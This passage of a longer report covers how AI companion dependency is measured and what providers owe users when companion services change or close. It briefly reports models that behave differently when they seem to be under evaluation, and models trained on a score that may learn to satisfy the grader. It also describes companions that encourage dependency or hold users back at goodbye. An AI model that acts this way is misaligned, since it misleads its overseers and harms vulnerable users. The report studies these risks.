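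*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of escalation by having a language model play one of four users, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. Over up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, handed over decisions to it, or did all three. The simulated user was told to keep escalating even if the chatbot resisted. In a control condition, the same user did none of this. Eight chatbot models were each tested five times with every combination of user and condition, for a total of 800 conversations.

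Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces) on seven signals, including accepting affection and endorsing itself as a substitute for people. According to the main judge, all eight models became more accepting of affection and of being treated as a person when the user escalated. Six showed a significant increase in overall reinforcement when the user escalated in all three ways. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices matter more than model size and that companies can change this behaviour.

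Memory needs its own tests. *PersistBench* (2026) checks whether a model brings stored details into unrelated conversations or uses them to flatter the user. For 150 of its examples, it embeds the question in a longer simulated conversation. One measure counts a conversation as a failure if any reply fails, which is closer to a user's experience than an average over replies. But the benchmark tests for misuse of memory, not dependency, and a companion that used its memory flawlessly could still replace all of its user's other conversations.

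A test of even 12 exchanges takes less than an evening, and its simulated user can't lose sleep, neglect a friend or miss the chatbot the next day. Longer tests can show how a model's behavior changes over time, but researchers must follow real people for weeks to learn whether a bond has formed.

### How an AI judge can be wrong

Hiring people to read 800 long conversations is expensive, so researchers use AI judges, and CoMPASS shows how much the results can depend on the choice of judge. The two judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, which many researchers would consider good, but their scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those 10, one judge's scores indicated that escalation had made a model better and the other's indicated that it had made the model worse.

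The high correlation came mostly from large differences between models, which judges can agree on even if they rank a single model's conversations differently. Within a single model's conversations, the judges' average correlation was only 0.47, and for one model it was 0.17. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how differently the judges used the bottom of the scale. They therefore trust the ranking of the models but treat the size of each effect as specific to the judge.

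The dependency score is the part of the benchmark most relevant to harmful dependency, but it is among the least reliable. The judges agreed especially poorly on two of its three signals: endorsing the AI as a substitute for people, and taking part in repeated requests for reassurance. Agreement on both fell below the researchers' planned cutoff for excluding a signal, though they kept both because a pilot had gone better.

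A single AI judge may also prefer models from its own family, according to *CompanionBench* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark meant to separate real support from a show of warmth. This risk applies to CoMPASS, where Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and served as one of the judges, and two of the eight models tested were newer versions of Claude. Using a second judge from another company at least revealed disagreements between judges.

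Adding judges helps, but their agreement can look stronger than it is. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes an evaluation in which three judges applied INTIMA's labels, rating each behaviour low, medium or high. All three gave different ratings in only 1.57% of cases, far below the 22% expected if they had guessed at random. But that figure doesn't count cases where two judges agreed and the third didn't, and if most behaviours are rare, three judges can agree simply by answering "low" each time. Human raters should check a random sample of the judgements, plus the cases where the judges disagreed.

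### OpenAI's emotional reliance scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which supplements the safety report published with the model, describes a test of emotional reliance that the company created for GPT-5's October 2025 update. AI models graded whether replies broke OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

The company has since made the test more demanding. In the current version, a simulated user reacts to what the model says, and the score is the percentage of all the model's messages in the conversation that comply with the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, gives these results, along with scores on a separate set of difficult cases for users under 18.

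| Model | Simulated conversations | Under-18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

Newer models did not always do better. Violations rose from 1.1% of messages for the June model to 3.9% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI considers the two models comparable on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations and in the under-18 cases. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

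A score of 96.1% is the share of individual replies without a violation. If violations were spread evenly, 38% of conversations with 12 replies would contain at least one. Violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the true share should be lower, but it can't be calculated from the published score. OpenAI also chose hard cases on purpose, so ordinary users will encounter violations far less often. Scores from different years aren't comparable because the cases, policies and graders have all changed.

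The tests also don't always predict what happens in live use. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June model on the simulated self-harm conversations, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm or emotional reliance when it tried the model with real users. Either the simulated users are unrealistic or the live measurements miss something, and the company said it would investigate. Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may also learn to recognise simulated conversations with lonely users.

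OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the cases and builds the grader, so a model can get a perfect score while doing something that the policy permits but that users come to depend on. An outside group could reduce this problem by running its own simulated users and grading the replies against its own criteria.

### Training a model to score well

Once a company has a dependency score, it can train a model to improve it. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried a related method on a small language model. For each message, their system writes five possible replies. Four small AI evaluators then rate each one for how well it supports the user's autonomy, how much it risks dependency, how coercive it is and how supportive it is. The system sends the reply with the highest combined score:

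score = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × support

On 200 test cases, choosing replies this way raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.41. The dependency rating fell only from 2.33 to 2.30, which accounts for about a tenth of the gain under the formula. Roughly four-fifths came from less coercive replies. A company that reported only the combined score could believe it had reduced dependency when it had mostly made its chatbot less coercive.

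The same evaluators picked the replies and graded them. Choosing the best of five replies by some measure will raise scores on that measure, even if its errors are random, because the selection favors replies that the evaluator overrated. In a small human check, one person compared 24 pairs and preferred the new system in 14. Random choice would produce at least 14 about a quarter of the time. Manir and Oates therefore present this result as a pilot.

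Training a model directly on dependency scores would give it an even stronger incentive to satisfy the evaluator. If the evaluator rewards mentions of friends, the model may mention friends in every reply, and lonely users will learn to ignore these mentions. A company can still train on the scores, but it should judge the result with measures it didn't use in training, and ultimately by what happens to users.

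### Monitoring live conversations

A company can also look for dependency among its users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Its 2026 system cards focus on how models respond, so people still cite this estimate. It is easy to confuse with another OpenAI estimate, which gave the same 0.15% figure for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* equates 0.15% of users with more than a million people, and notes that OpenAI's figures rely on internal classifiers that nobody outside the company has verified.

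OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is closer to harmful dependency than to attachment in general. But the classifier can use only what people write, so it will miss a man who never mentions that he has stopped seeing his brother, and it may count a novelist drafting love letters to a machine.

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when the condition it detects is rare. If 0.15% of a million users have a heightened attachment, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 1,200 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

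| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,185 | 988,815 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,200 of the 11,185 flags are correct, or about 11%. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting false alarms. To make half its flags correct without missing more cases, this detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.12%.

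The same arithmetic applies to the 0.15% estimate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% even if nobody were attached. False positives also make trends hard to see. If the number of attached users doubled, the detector in the example would flag only 11% more people, since most of its original flags were false. A company that watched its total number of flags could easily miss the change.

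Concentrating on a higher-risk group makes each flag more likely to be correct. If 5% of people who talk to a romantic persona every night had a heightened attachment, 81% of the flags in that group would be correct. Requiring flags in several separate weeks also helps, but only partly, because some people are wrongly flagged week after week. A novelist flagged because of the book she is writing, for example, will be flagged every week until she finishes it.

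Researchers who read whole conversations can pick up more context than a detector. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines 12 conversations with AI companions, each from a different person and each containing at least one indicator of relational harm. In these conversations, dependence tended to appear alongside signs such as seeing the chatbot as a genuine companion and sharing private troubles with it. Many contented users do both, so a detector that treats these signs as evidence of harm will produce false alarms.

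Companies can't easily have staff check every flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Human review also means a stranger reads conversations the user thought were private. In the example above, eight or nine of every ten users whose chats were read would have been flagged by mistake.

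A flag that is probably wrong justifies only responses that would do little harm to someone flagged by mistake. The model could take extra care to let the user leave when she says goodbye, or ask in passing whether she has told anyone else about the problem. The product could offer her an optional time limit. It should not lock her account, message her family or switch her companion to a colder model, because a mistaken switch would cause the kind of loss that users grieve over. Stronger offers of help should wait for evidence from the user herself, such as a message saying she has tried to stop and can't.

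Signs of suicidal intent are different, because missing a real case could lead to a death, while showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Even then, a weak flag is better grounds for showing the helpline than for calling the police.

Monitoring can also focus on the model's replies instead of the user's state, which avoids diagnosing anyone. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations from users who had agreed to this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted policy violations. It predicted that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. This method uses real users' messages, so it avoids the artificial feel of simulated ones. But it changes only the final reply, so it can't show how weeks with the new model would have changed the conversation or the user.

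### A trial for a new memory feature

Suppose a company wants to release a memory feature that brings up users' past emotional conversations without being asked. Benchmarks could catch its cruder faults in a day, but the company would need a randomised trial to find out whether the feature makes people dependent.

The company recruits 5,000 adults who already use its product for companionship or emotional support, and randomly assigns half to get the new feature and half to keep the existing memory. Typical users would be a poor choice because, if only 0.15% of them were harmfully dependent, detecting even a doubling would take more than 15,000 people in each group. Participants talk to the chatbot as much as they like and about whatever they like, so that practical requests can turn into emotional conversations if the feature has that effect.

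| Weeks | What happens | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Everyone uses the existing memory | Starting levels of all outcomes |
| 3–14 | Half the participants get the new feature | Weekly: enjoyment of the last chat, pull towards the next, sleep, time with people |
| 14 | Interviews | Loss of control, displacement, lasting damage, benefits |
| 15–16 | A random half of the new-feature group goes back to the old memory | Distress, sleep, contact with people, attempts to restore the feature |
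| 17–28 | The feature returns for those who want it | Whether any distress or benefit has lasted |

The main outcome is the percentage of people in each group who meet the definition of harmful dependency at week 14. Interviewers decide this without knowing which type of memory a person's chatbot had. The secondary outcomes are loneliness, answers to the Lubben questions about friends and family, and the benefits people report. The weekly ratings would show who wants the chatbot more while liking it less. The company records hours of use but doesn't count them as a good or bad result.

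The withdrawal period can distinguish attachment from displacement. If people who lose the feature are sad for a few days but otherwise live as before, they were probably attached to it. If they start sleeping longer and seeing friends more, the feature had been taking up that time. Participants learn before they enrol that a pause may happen, get a week's notice, and can refuse it without leaving the trial. Their companion's persona and past conversations stay in place because the aim is to test the loss of one feature, not the loss of the whole companion.

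Before the trial begins, the company should publish its rule for blocking the release. One reasonable rule is to release the feature only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in harmful dependency is entirely below two percentage points. Suppose that 4% of people with the existing memory are harmfully dependent at week 14, and that 1,900 people in each group finish the trial. If the feature makes no difference, it will pass nearly nine times out of ten. If 5.5% of people with the new feature are harmfully dependent in the trial, the interval reaches almost three points, and the company doesn't release it. An inconclusive trial also blocks the release, so the company has a reason to recruit enough people.

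A margin of two percentage points is generous, because it would permit almost 20,000 extra cases among a million similar users. People outside the product team should therefore set the margin, and it should be smaller for a company with a very large number of such users, although halving it would require about four times as many participants. The feature should also have to show some benefit, because without one it isn't worth even a small risk. In the month-long trial, memory did not make a chatbot more likeable or helpful.

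An independent board should review the results after four and eight weeks of use. It should pause the trial if suicide attempts or hospital admissions are more common with the new feature, without waiting for statistical certainty. If many people are still distressed two weeks after the pause ends, the board should also delay the release until the company has a gentler way to switch the feature off.

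Twelve weeks may still be too short to detect a bond that takes a year to become a problem. After the release, the company could keep a random 5% of consenting users on the old memory for another year and repeat the interviews. If the gap between the groups exceeded the published margin, the company should immediately stop offering the feature to new users, but give existing users notice before removing it, because some of them would have spent a year with a companion that asks how they are.

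## What providers owe users when a product changes or ends

In July 2026, people who had built companions in Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot app, got six days' notice before losing them entirely, one day less than participants in that imagined trial would get before losing a single feature of theirs.

### The closures in China

ByteDance told users of its app Doubao on Friday 3 July that the characters they had made would stop working on 15 July, according to The Next Web (2026). Alibaba announced the next day that it would disable Qwen's characters on 10 July. Doubao's users therefore had 12 days' notice and Qwen's had six, though Just Security puts the notice at ten days. Tencent had already removed similar characters from its app Yuanbao on 30 June. The companies removed only these persona chatbots. They called them "agents", but Chinese product teams use the same word for software that carries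 out tasks, as Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

Nobody has published how many people lost a companion. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* gives Doubao 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen 167 million, but most of those users may never have made a character. ByteDance last counted characters in 2024, when there were more than 8 million and Doubao had 26 million monthly users. That count is a poor guide to how many people had companions, because some people made several characters and others made tutors or story characters.

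Doubao kept a read-only archive of the conversations until 15 October. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) describes the same three-month window at both apps, but both articles in The Next Web say that Qwen's users would lose their settings and past conversations at the shutdown. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could build a new character. Neither company let users move a character's accumulated memory to another product.

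The closures coincided with new national rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Five government agencies had published them on 10 April, giving the companies 96 days to prepare. The rules bar virtual partners and relatives for minors, but they don't forbid companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for older people. ByteDance kept Maoxiang open under the same rules. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the two companies cited uncertainty about what the rules would require. In response to that uncertainty, they chose the cautious option of removing the characters.

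### What the Chinese rules require

The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. The table draws on a full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and covers the articles that matter most for dependency and endings.

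| Article | What providers must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Avoid catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependency or addiction and damages their real relationships | How to measure dependency |
| 10 | Meet safety requirements at every stage, including upgrades and termination; never make dependency or the replacement of social contact a goal | What a safe termination involves |
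| 16 | Let users copy and delete their chat histories and other interaction data | The format of the copy, and whether it includes the character's settings |
| 19 | Stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation | Whether an ordinary "good night" counts as asking to leave |
| 20 | Tell users before ending the service or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly | How far in advance, and what to tell them |

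Translations of Article 8 differ on whether inducing dependency is enough to break the rule. In Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), as in the Japanese version, the banned conduct includes damage to relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the parts with "or", so inducing dependency would be enough on its own. On that reading, a provider might break the rule with a companion that a housebound woman relies on every day, even if it harms nothing else in her life.

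Article 19 addresses the replies that De Freitas and his colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps. Users can ask to leave by button, voice or keyword, and the provider must not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. A character that answers "before you go, I want to say one more thing" seems to obstruct them in this way. The article covers users of every age, whereas the American laws on such tactics protect minors.

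The largest omission is a minimum notice period, so a provider could announce on Monday that it will close on Tuesday and still have given advance notice. Article 20 also applies only when a provider stops the service, so it wouldn't help someone whose companion starts responding coldly after an update. A major technical change can trigger a new safety assessment, but that goes to regulators, not users. According to Just Security, the assessment also doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category. The rules don't cover refunds, moving a character elsewhere or helping people after the service has ended.

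Article 16 requires providers to offer a way to copy chat histories, contrary to The Next Web's report that the rules give users no right to take their data with them. But the article took effect five days after the closing date Qwen had announced for its characters. Doubao's archive was still open by then, though the text is unclear on whether a provider can meet the requirement by telling people to take screenshots.

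Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, a much heavier penalty, but users would then lose their companions too.

Later technical standards may fill some of these gaps, for example by setting a notice period or a file format for exports. According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis of the draft rules (2026), Chinese officials often write general requirements and leave definitions and methods of compliance to standards bodies. The Chinese legal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules for not making clear which companies they regulate, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction would matter for a companion app that has to close because another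 company shuts down the model it runs on.

### How users reacted

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. She told the Associated Press that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with him over two years and never got to say goodbye (Fu, 2026, *‘I still miss him’*). She said it was as if their parents had forced them to separate. Other users deleted the apps in protest, loaded their old conversations into rival services, or urged people to call the authorities and the companies.

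Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a postgraduate student from Kunming whose Doubao companion, Scaramouche, was based on a video game character. She sometimes talked to him for more than five hours a day, and she credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. On their last day they went back over shared memories, such as watching fireworks, and she told him, "No matter what, I will find you again." She has since built similar characters on other platforms, but all have disappointed her. She said she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the closure, but she objected to how blunt it was, which she felt ignored what users had put into the relationship.

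A user surnamed Chen had modelled her character on a former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone reports that her chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she was overcome with grief, tried to move her data to Maoxiang, and paid for another copy elsewhere. She said she would gladly pay for the feature if Doubao reopened it.

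Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security, because their small children had been using AI companions heavily. Journalists found the handful of people in these reports because they were upset, so their accounts are weak evidence of how most users felt. They are more useful for showing what users may need but not get when a product ends. Li Linlin wanted a goodbye, the student wanted the company to treat the relationship as more than a feature, and Chen probably needed help to stop.

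### Does a provider owe its users anything?

The case that providers owe users a duty when a companion ends rests on four claims: the provider invited people to rely on the companion, profited from that reliance, could foresee that a sudden ending would hurt some of them, and alone controls how the ending happens. If these claims are true, a provider that ends a companion carelessly is like a driver who offers a stranger a lift and then leaves him on the motorway. The driver didn't have to offer the lift, but once the stranger was in the car, the driver became responsible for letting him out somewhere safe.

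Companion apps clearly invite users to form a bond, because they sell a relationship. Doubao is a general assistant, but ByteDance gave users tools to create a character with a history, a personality and a voice, and Chen used them to rebuild a man she had loved. The claim that a provider invited the bond is weaker when someone turned an assistant into a companion without such tools. Even then, the provider may have encouraged the bond by giving the assistant a warm persona, having it remember personal troubles or sending unprompted messages. A provider that did more to encourage the bond owes more care when it ends.

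Profit is a less reliable premise. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. But the argument doesn't really need profit. A charity that drives patients to dialysis makes no money from them, and it would still be wrong for it to cancel a ride without telling them. Profit matters more for deciding who should pay for a decent ending, because a company that earned money from years of attachment has a weak excuse for saying it can't afford one.

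Before 2023, providers could fairly have said they didn't know users might grieve when a product changed or ended. Since then, users have publicly mourned the changes to Replika's companions, the closure of Soulmate and the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and researchers have published studies of all three. Providers can now foresee that some users will grieve, but they still can't predict how many. This supports cheap precautions for everyone more than expensive ones.

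The claim about control needs the most qualification. Regulators can force a change, as Italy's did with Replika. A company can run out of money, and the developer of a small app may find out that the model it relies on is closing only when everyone else does. However, a provider that can't choose the date usually still controls what it tells users and whether they can save their conversations. For example, ByteDance and Alibaba didn't write the Chinese rules, but they decided when to tell users how they would respond.

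A provider that invites users to rely on its service has a duty to take reasonable care when ending it. This doesn't oblige the provider to keep the service going, because it can invite reliance without promising that the service will last forever. If it did make that promise, by advertising a companion who will "always be there", it is accountable for much more.

### Therapists, implants and video games

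Therapy offers the closest professional rules. Kelly and colleagues quote the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which requires psychologists to end therapy when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. They must first counsel the client about the ending and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the client or whoever is paying makes that impossible. A therapist who is closing her practice therefore normally has to prepare her clients before she stops seeing them.

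Kelly and colleagues point out that a therapist and client can negotiate an ending, while a company usually ends an AI service alone and for operational reasons. A therapist also knows her few dozen clients, while a company may have millions of users it has never met. A therapist can refer a client to a colleague, but a woman who has lost Scaramouche isn't looking for another provider of the same service. Companies can still prepare users for the ending and list other sources of help, as therapists do, but they mostly can't judge when each person is ready.

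The problem is harsher for people who join trials of implanted devices. After running into financial trouble, the American company Second Sight stopped repairing and improving the retinal implants of more than 350 people. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, tells sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, for participants to keep receiving a treatment that has helped them and that they still need.

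Sponsors of implant trials have to plan aftercare at the start because a company that has failed can't pay for it. That timing is the useful part of the comparison with AI companions, which differ from implants in other ways. A companion isn't inside the user's body, and losing it doesn't require surgery. Trial participants also accept risks for the benefit of others, which gives them a claim that ordinary customers lack. Finally, the duty to continue depends on the trial having shown a benefit, and month-long trials of chatbots have mostly found little average effect on wellbeing.

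The video game campaign Stop Killing Games makes a more modest request. It asks publishers to leave games in a state that lets owners keep playing without the publisher's support, rather than to run servers indefinitely. The campaign began after Ubisoft, a French publisher, shut down the servers of its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, which left people who had bought it unable to play even alone. It gathered more than a million signatures in Europe.

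That request fits a companion poorly for two reasons. Every copy of *The Crew* was much the same, and a fan with a server could host it for others, but a companion depends on one user's private history and on a model that may be the company's most valuable asset. An abandoned companion could also encourage a user's delusion, which an abandoned racing game is unlikely to do. The campaign's better idea is that a developer who plans for the end while building a product can leave users something that works at little cost. For a companion, that could mean keeping its persona and memories in a format that other software can read.

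### Notice and a plain explanation

Recent endings have come with very different amounts of warning.

| Ending | Warning to users | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's role play, February 2023 | None | The app and the companion's name |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | A few days | Whatever they saved themselves |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Their conversations, continued by other models |
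| Qwen's characters, July 2026 | 6 days | Nothing in the app, according to The Next Web |
| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | 12 days | A read-only archive for three months |

No study has compared notice periods, so any number is a judgement. Ninety days would be a reasonable default for a planned closure, giving users time to save their records, tell a friend or therapist, try the alternatives and have several last conversations instead of one. Kelly and colleagues recommend a minimum notice period with repeated countdown reminders. Users should be able to adjust the reminders, since some may not want to see "41 days left" every time they open the app.

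Long notice can harm users. Some will spend those weeks dreading the date, and others may talk to the companion more than ever. It also costs money. At the rate Character.AI was losing money, three more months would cost $24 million to $27 million, more than the $20 million Disney had offered to license some of the company's intellectual property. But 凤凰网 puts the app's monthly users at about 12 million, so the cost is roughly $2 per user. A company that set aside a few cents per user each month while it was growing could pay for an orderly ending later. Regulators could require large companion services to keep such a fund out of creditors' reach. A service could also reduce the cost by taking no new users in its last months.

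Kelly and colleagues classify endings by whether the provider planned them and whether it warned users. The hardest to excuse is what they call "silent discontinuation", in which a provider plans a change, such as a model update or a paywall, and users find out when the companion behaves differently. This is harder to excuse than an emergency because the provider knew about the change and didn't tell users, while in an emergency it may not know the date before they do.

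An honest explanation takes little effort. Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" in its notice, so users could not tell who had made the decision or whether it was final. Someone who blames the regulator might write to the regulator, and someone who expects the feature to return might wait for it, as Chen seems half inclined to do. A useful notice would include the reason, the date, who decided, whether the service may come back and what users can save. If lawyers worry that a frank reason could be used against the company in court, they can remove any admission of fault and still give users a meaningful reason.

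Character.AI's users received a clearer message but no shutdown date. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told them in October that the company had begun a court-supervised sale, and that the service was still running but would be wound down unless the company found a bid that allowed it to continue. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and a court hearing for 3 and 4 December. Users therefore had about seven weeks to prepare for a shutdown that might not happen. That is uncomfortable, but a company in a bankruptcy sale can't honestly offer more certainty than it has.

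### Records, and who else gets them

If a phone screen holds 200 words, Li Linlin would need 3,500 screenshots to save 700,000 words, which would take her nearly ten hours at ten seconds each. A company can produce the same record as a file in seconds.

A usable export would contain the full conversations with dates, the instructions that defined the persona, and the stored memory. It should come in both a version that people can read and one that other software can load. For mental health tools, Kelly and colleagues suggest adding a short summary of the user's goals, the skills they have practised and their crisis plan. An optional summary could also help users of other companions, because few people in distress will search two years of chat for advice that once worked.

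As 凤凰网 observes, a chat log can't preserve how a character would answer next. A provider should say this when it offers the download, so that people don't blame themselves when a copy of the character sounds wrong. An exported file of someone's most intimate conversations could also reach a partner or an employer. The provider can reduce this privacy risk by encrypting the file and confirming the user's identity, though both steps make exporting harder for people who are upset or short of time.

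Users also have an interest in who receives the provider's copy of their data. Character.AI planned to sell all or most of its assets in bankruptcy. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. In late November, Reyes (2026) reported in *Character.AI Chat Auction* that 42 attorneys general wanted to block the sale of chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

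China's rules take the opposite approach and require explicit consent before a provider passes interaction data to a third party, unless another law provides otherwise. Consent is the better rule for conversations this private. A flat ban on transfer would have a drawback, because a buyer would need the characters' histories to keep them going, and some users would be delighted to see the histories transferred. The company could ask each person to choose between moving the conversations to the new owner and deleting them, and treat silence as a refusal. For children's accounts, the safer default is to delete the conversations after allowing time to export them.

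### Old versions, refunds and released models

When a product continues but its model changes, the provider can keep the old version available for a while, as OpenAI does for some organisations. Business customers also get more warning. Developers who used ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in their own software got about three months' warning of its removal, while people who talked to it in the app got two weeks. There is no obvious reason to give only businesses time to adjust.

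Anthropic has gone further on preserving models. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing each model about its preferences before retirement. Its reasons included the models' possible welfare and the loss to users who value a particular model. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept that model available to paying subscribers. The company could bring a model back from stored weights, but users can't talk to a model while it is in storage. The commitment also doesn't extend past the company's closure, when users would be most likely to need it.

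Requiring every provider to offer old models indefinitely would be too much, because each new release would add another old model to run and monitor. Keeping the old version available alongside the new one for a fixed period of about three months, to ordinary subscribers at the usual price, would meet most of the need. If many people were still using the old version at the end, the provider could extend the period or charge what the old version costs to run.

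When a service closes, the company should refund the unused part of each subscription. If someone pays $60 for a year and the service closes after four months, the company owes her $40. It should also refund unspent virtual currency and stop automatic renewals as soon as it announces the closure. 凤凰网 reports that Character.AI's subscriptions were due to keep renewing during the sale process. That may be defensible while the service works, but people should have to opt in to paying again for something that may soon disappear. Refunds don't help people who used the service for free, and companies shouldn't use them to compensate for grief, because they would have to judge how attached each person was to the companion.

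The most ambitious proposal is to release the model itself so that users can run it. This is usually a bad idea for a large general model because anyone could remove its safeguards, the company could never withdraw it, and few users own computers that could run it. Releasing a model also makes little sense if the company retired it as unsafe.

Release makes more sense for small products. When Embodied, the maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, ran out of money in late 2024, it released software that let technically capable owners keep the robots working from a home computer. A companion app built on an open-weight model could publish the model's name and whatever the company had added to it. Volunteers would have a fair chance of recreating the companion users knew, though nobody would be responsible for monitoring what it said.

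### Users at risk

Some users will be in danger when a service closes, and the company will know only some of them. Kelly and colleagues note that people often use AI mental health tools because no human clinician is available. A closure plan that relies on handing everyone to a therapist will therefore fail where it is needed most. Kelly and colleagues recommend automatic safeguards as a minimum, with human staff where possible. These safeguards include detecting explicit talk of suicide, offering a crisis line in one tap, and listing free or low-cost local services.

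The list should go to every user, because selecting people by their apparent risk would miss those who hide it and could embarrass those selected. Character.AI's notice linked to a page of support resources, which is a start, but a short explanation of what to say when someone answers the phone would help more. Staff time is the main expense, so a company with a million attached users can't telephone them all. It could instead pay an existing helpline to prepare for more calls during the final week and the month afterwards.

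China's rules require a provider to intervene in a crisis, but they don't cover the weeks after a companion service closes. A user who was all right on the last evening may not be ten days later, when the companion would normally have asked how she was. The provider should keep an email address or help page open during those weeks, which costs little compared with running the companion.

### Three objections

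When users agree to terms that let a service change or stop at any time, they don't give the provider permission to end it carelessly. The provider can cite those terms to someone who demands that a companion run forever, but they are a poor answer to someone who wanted three months' notice. A tenant whose lease allows the landlord to sell the building would still expect to hear about the sale before she has to move out. People also accept the terms before any bond exists. Dana agreed to hers when she wanted a recipe, and she couldn't have weighed a loss that depended on two years of later conversations. Providers who want to rely on consent should repeat the warning that the service may change or end once someone is using it as a companion.

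The second objection is that an unsafe model can't be left running for 90 days. That is true, and the Chinese rules similarly let providers announce a closure promptly when they can't give advance notice. But the company should be excused only from duties that would prolong the danger, so it should still let people download their conversations. It should also have to show that the danger was urgent. A company that had known about a fault for six months while collecting subscriptions could have spent part of that time preparing users.

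Chen's story supports the worry that exports prolong dependency. The closure interrupted her addiction, and a doctor might reasonably wish she had had no data to move. But withholding the file would probably not have stopped her, since she had built the first version from her own memories and could do so again. The student from Kunming kept configuring new versions of Scaramouche even though none of them worked. Denying people their records would also punish those who only want to keep them. In the Weibo posts that Ling and Zou studied, that wish came up much more often than rebuilding.

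A provider could separate the two uses by giving everyone the readable conversations immediately and offering the file for rebuilding the character on request, along with advice about setting a limit on the attempt. Whether a delay would help is an open question. To test it, a closing service could take the users who request the rebuilding file and agree to participate, give half of them the file at once and the other half after 30 days, and compare how they were sleeping and how much time they spent on the copy three months later. Another organisation would have to run the follow-up, because the company might no longer exist by then.
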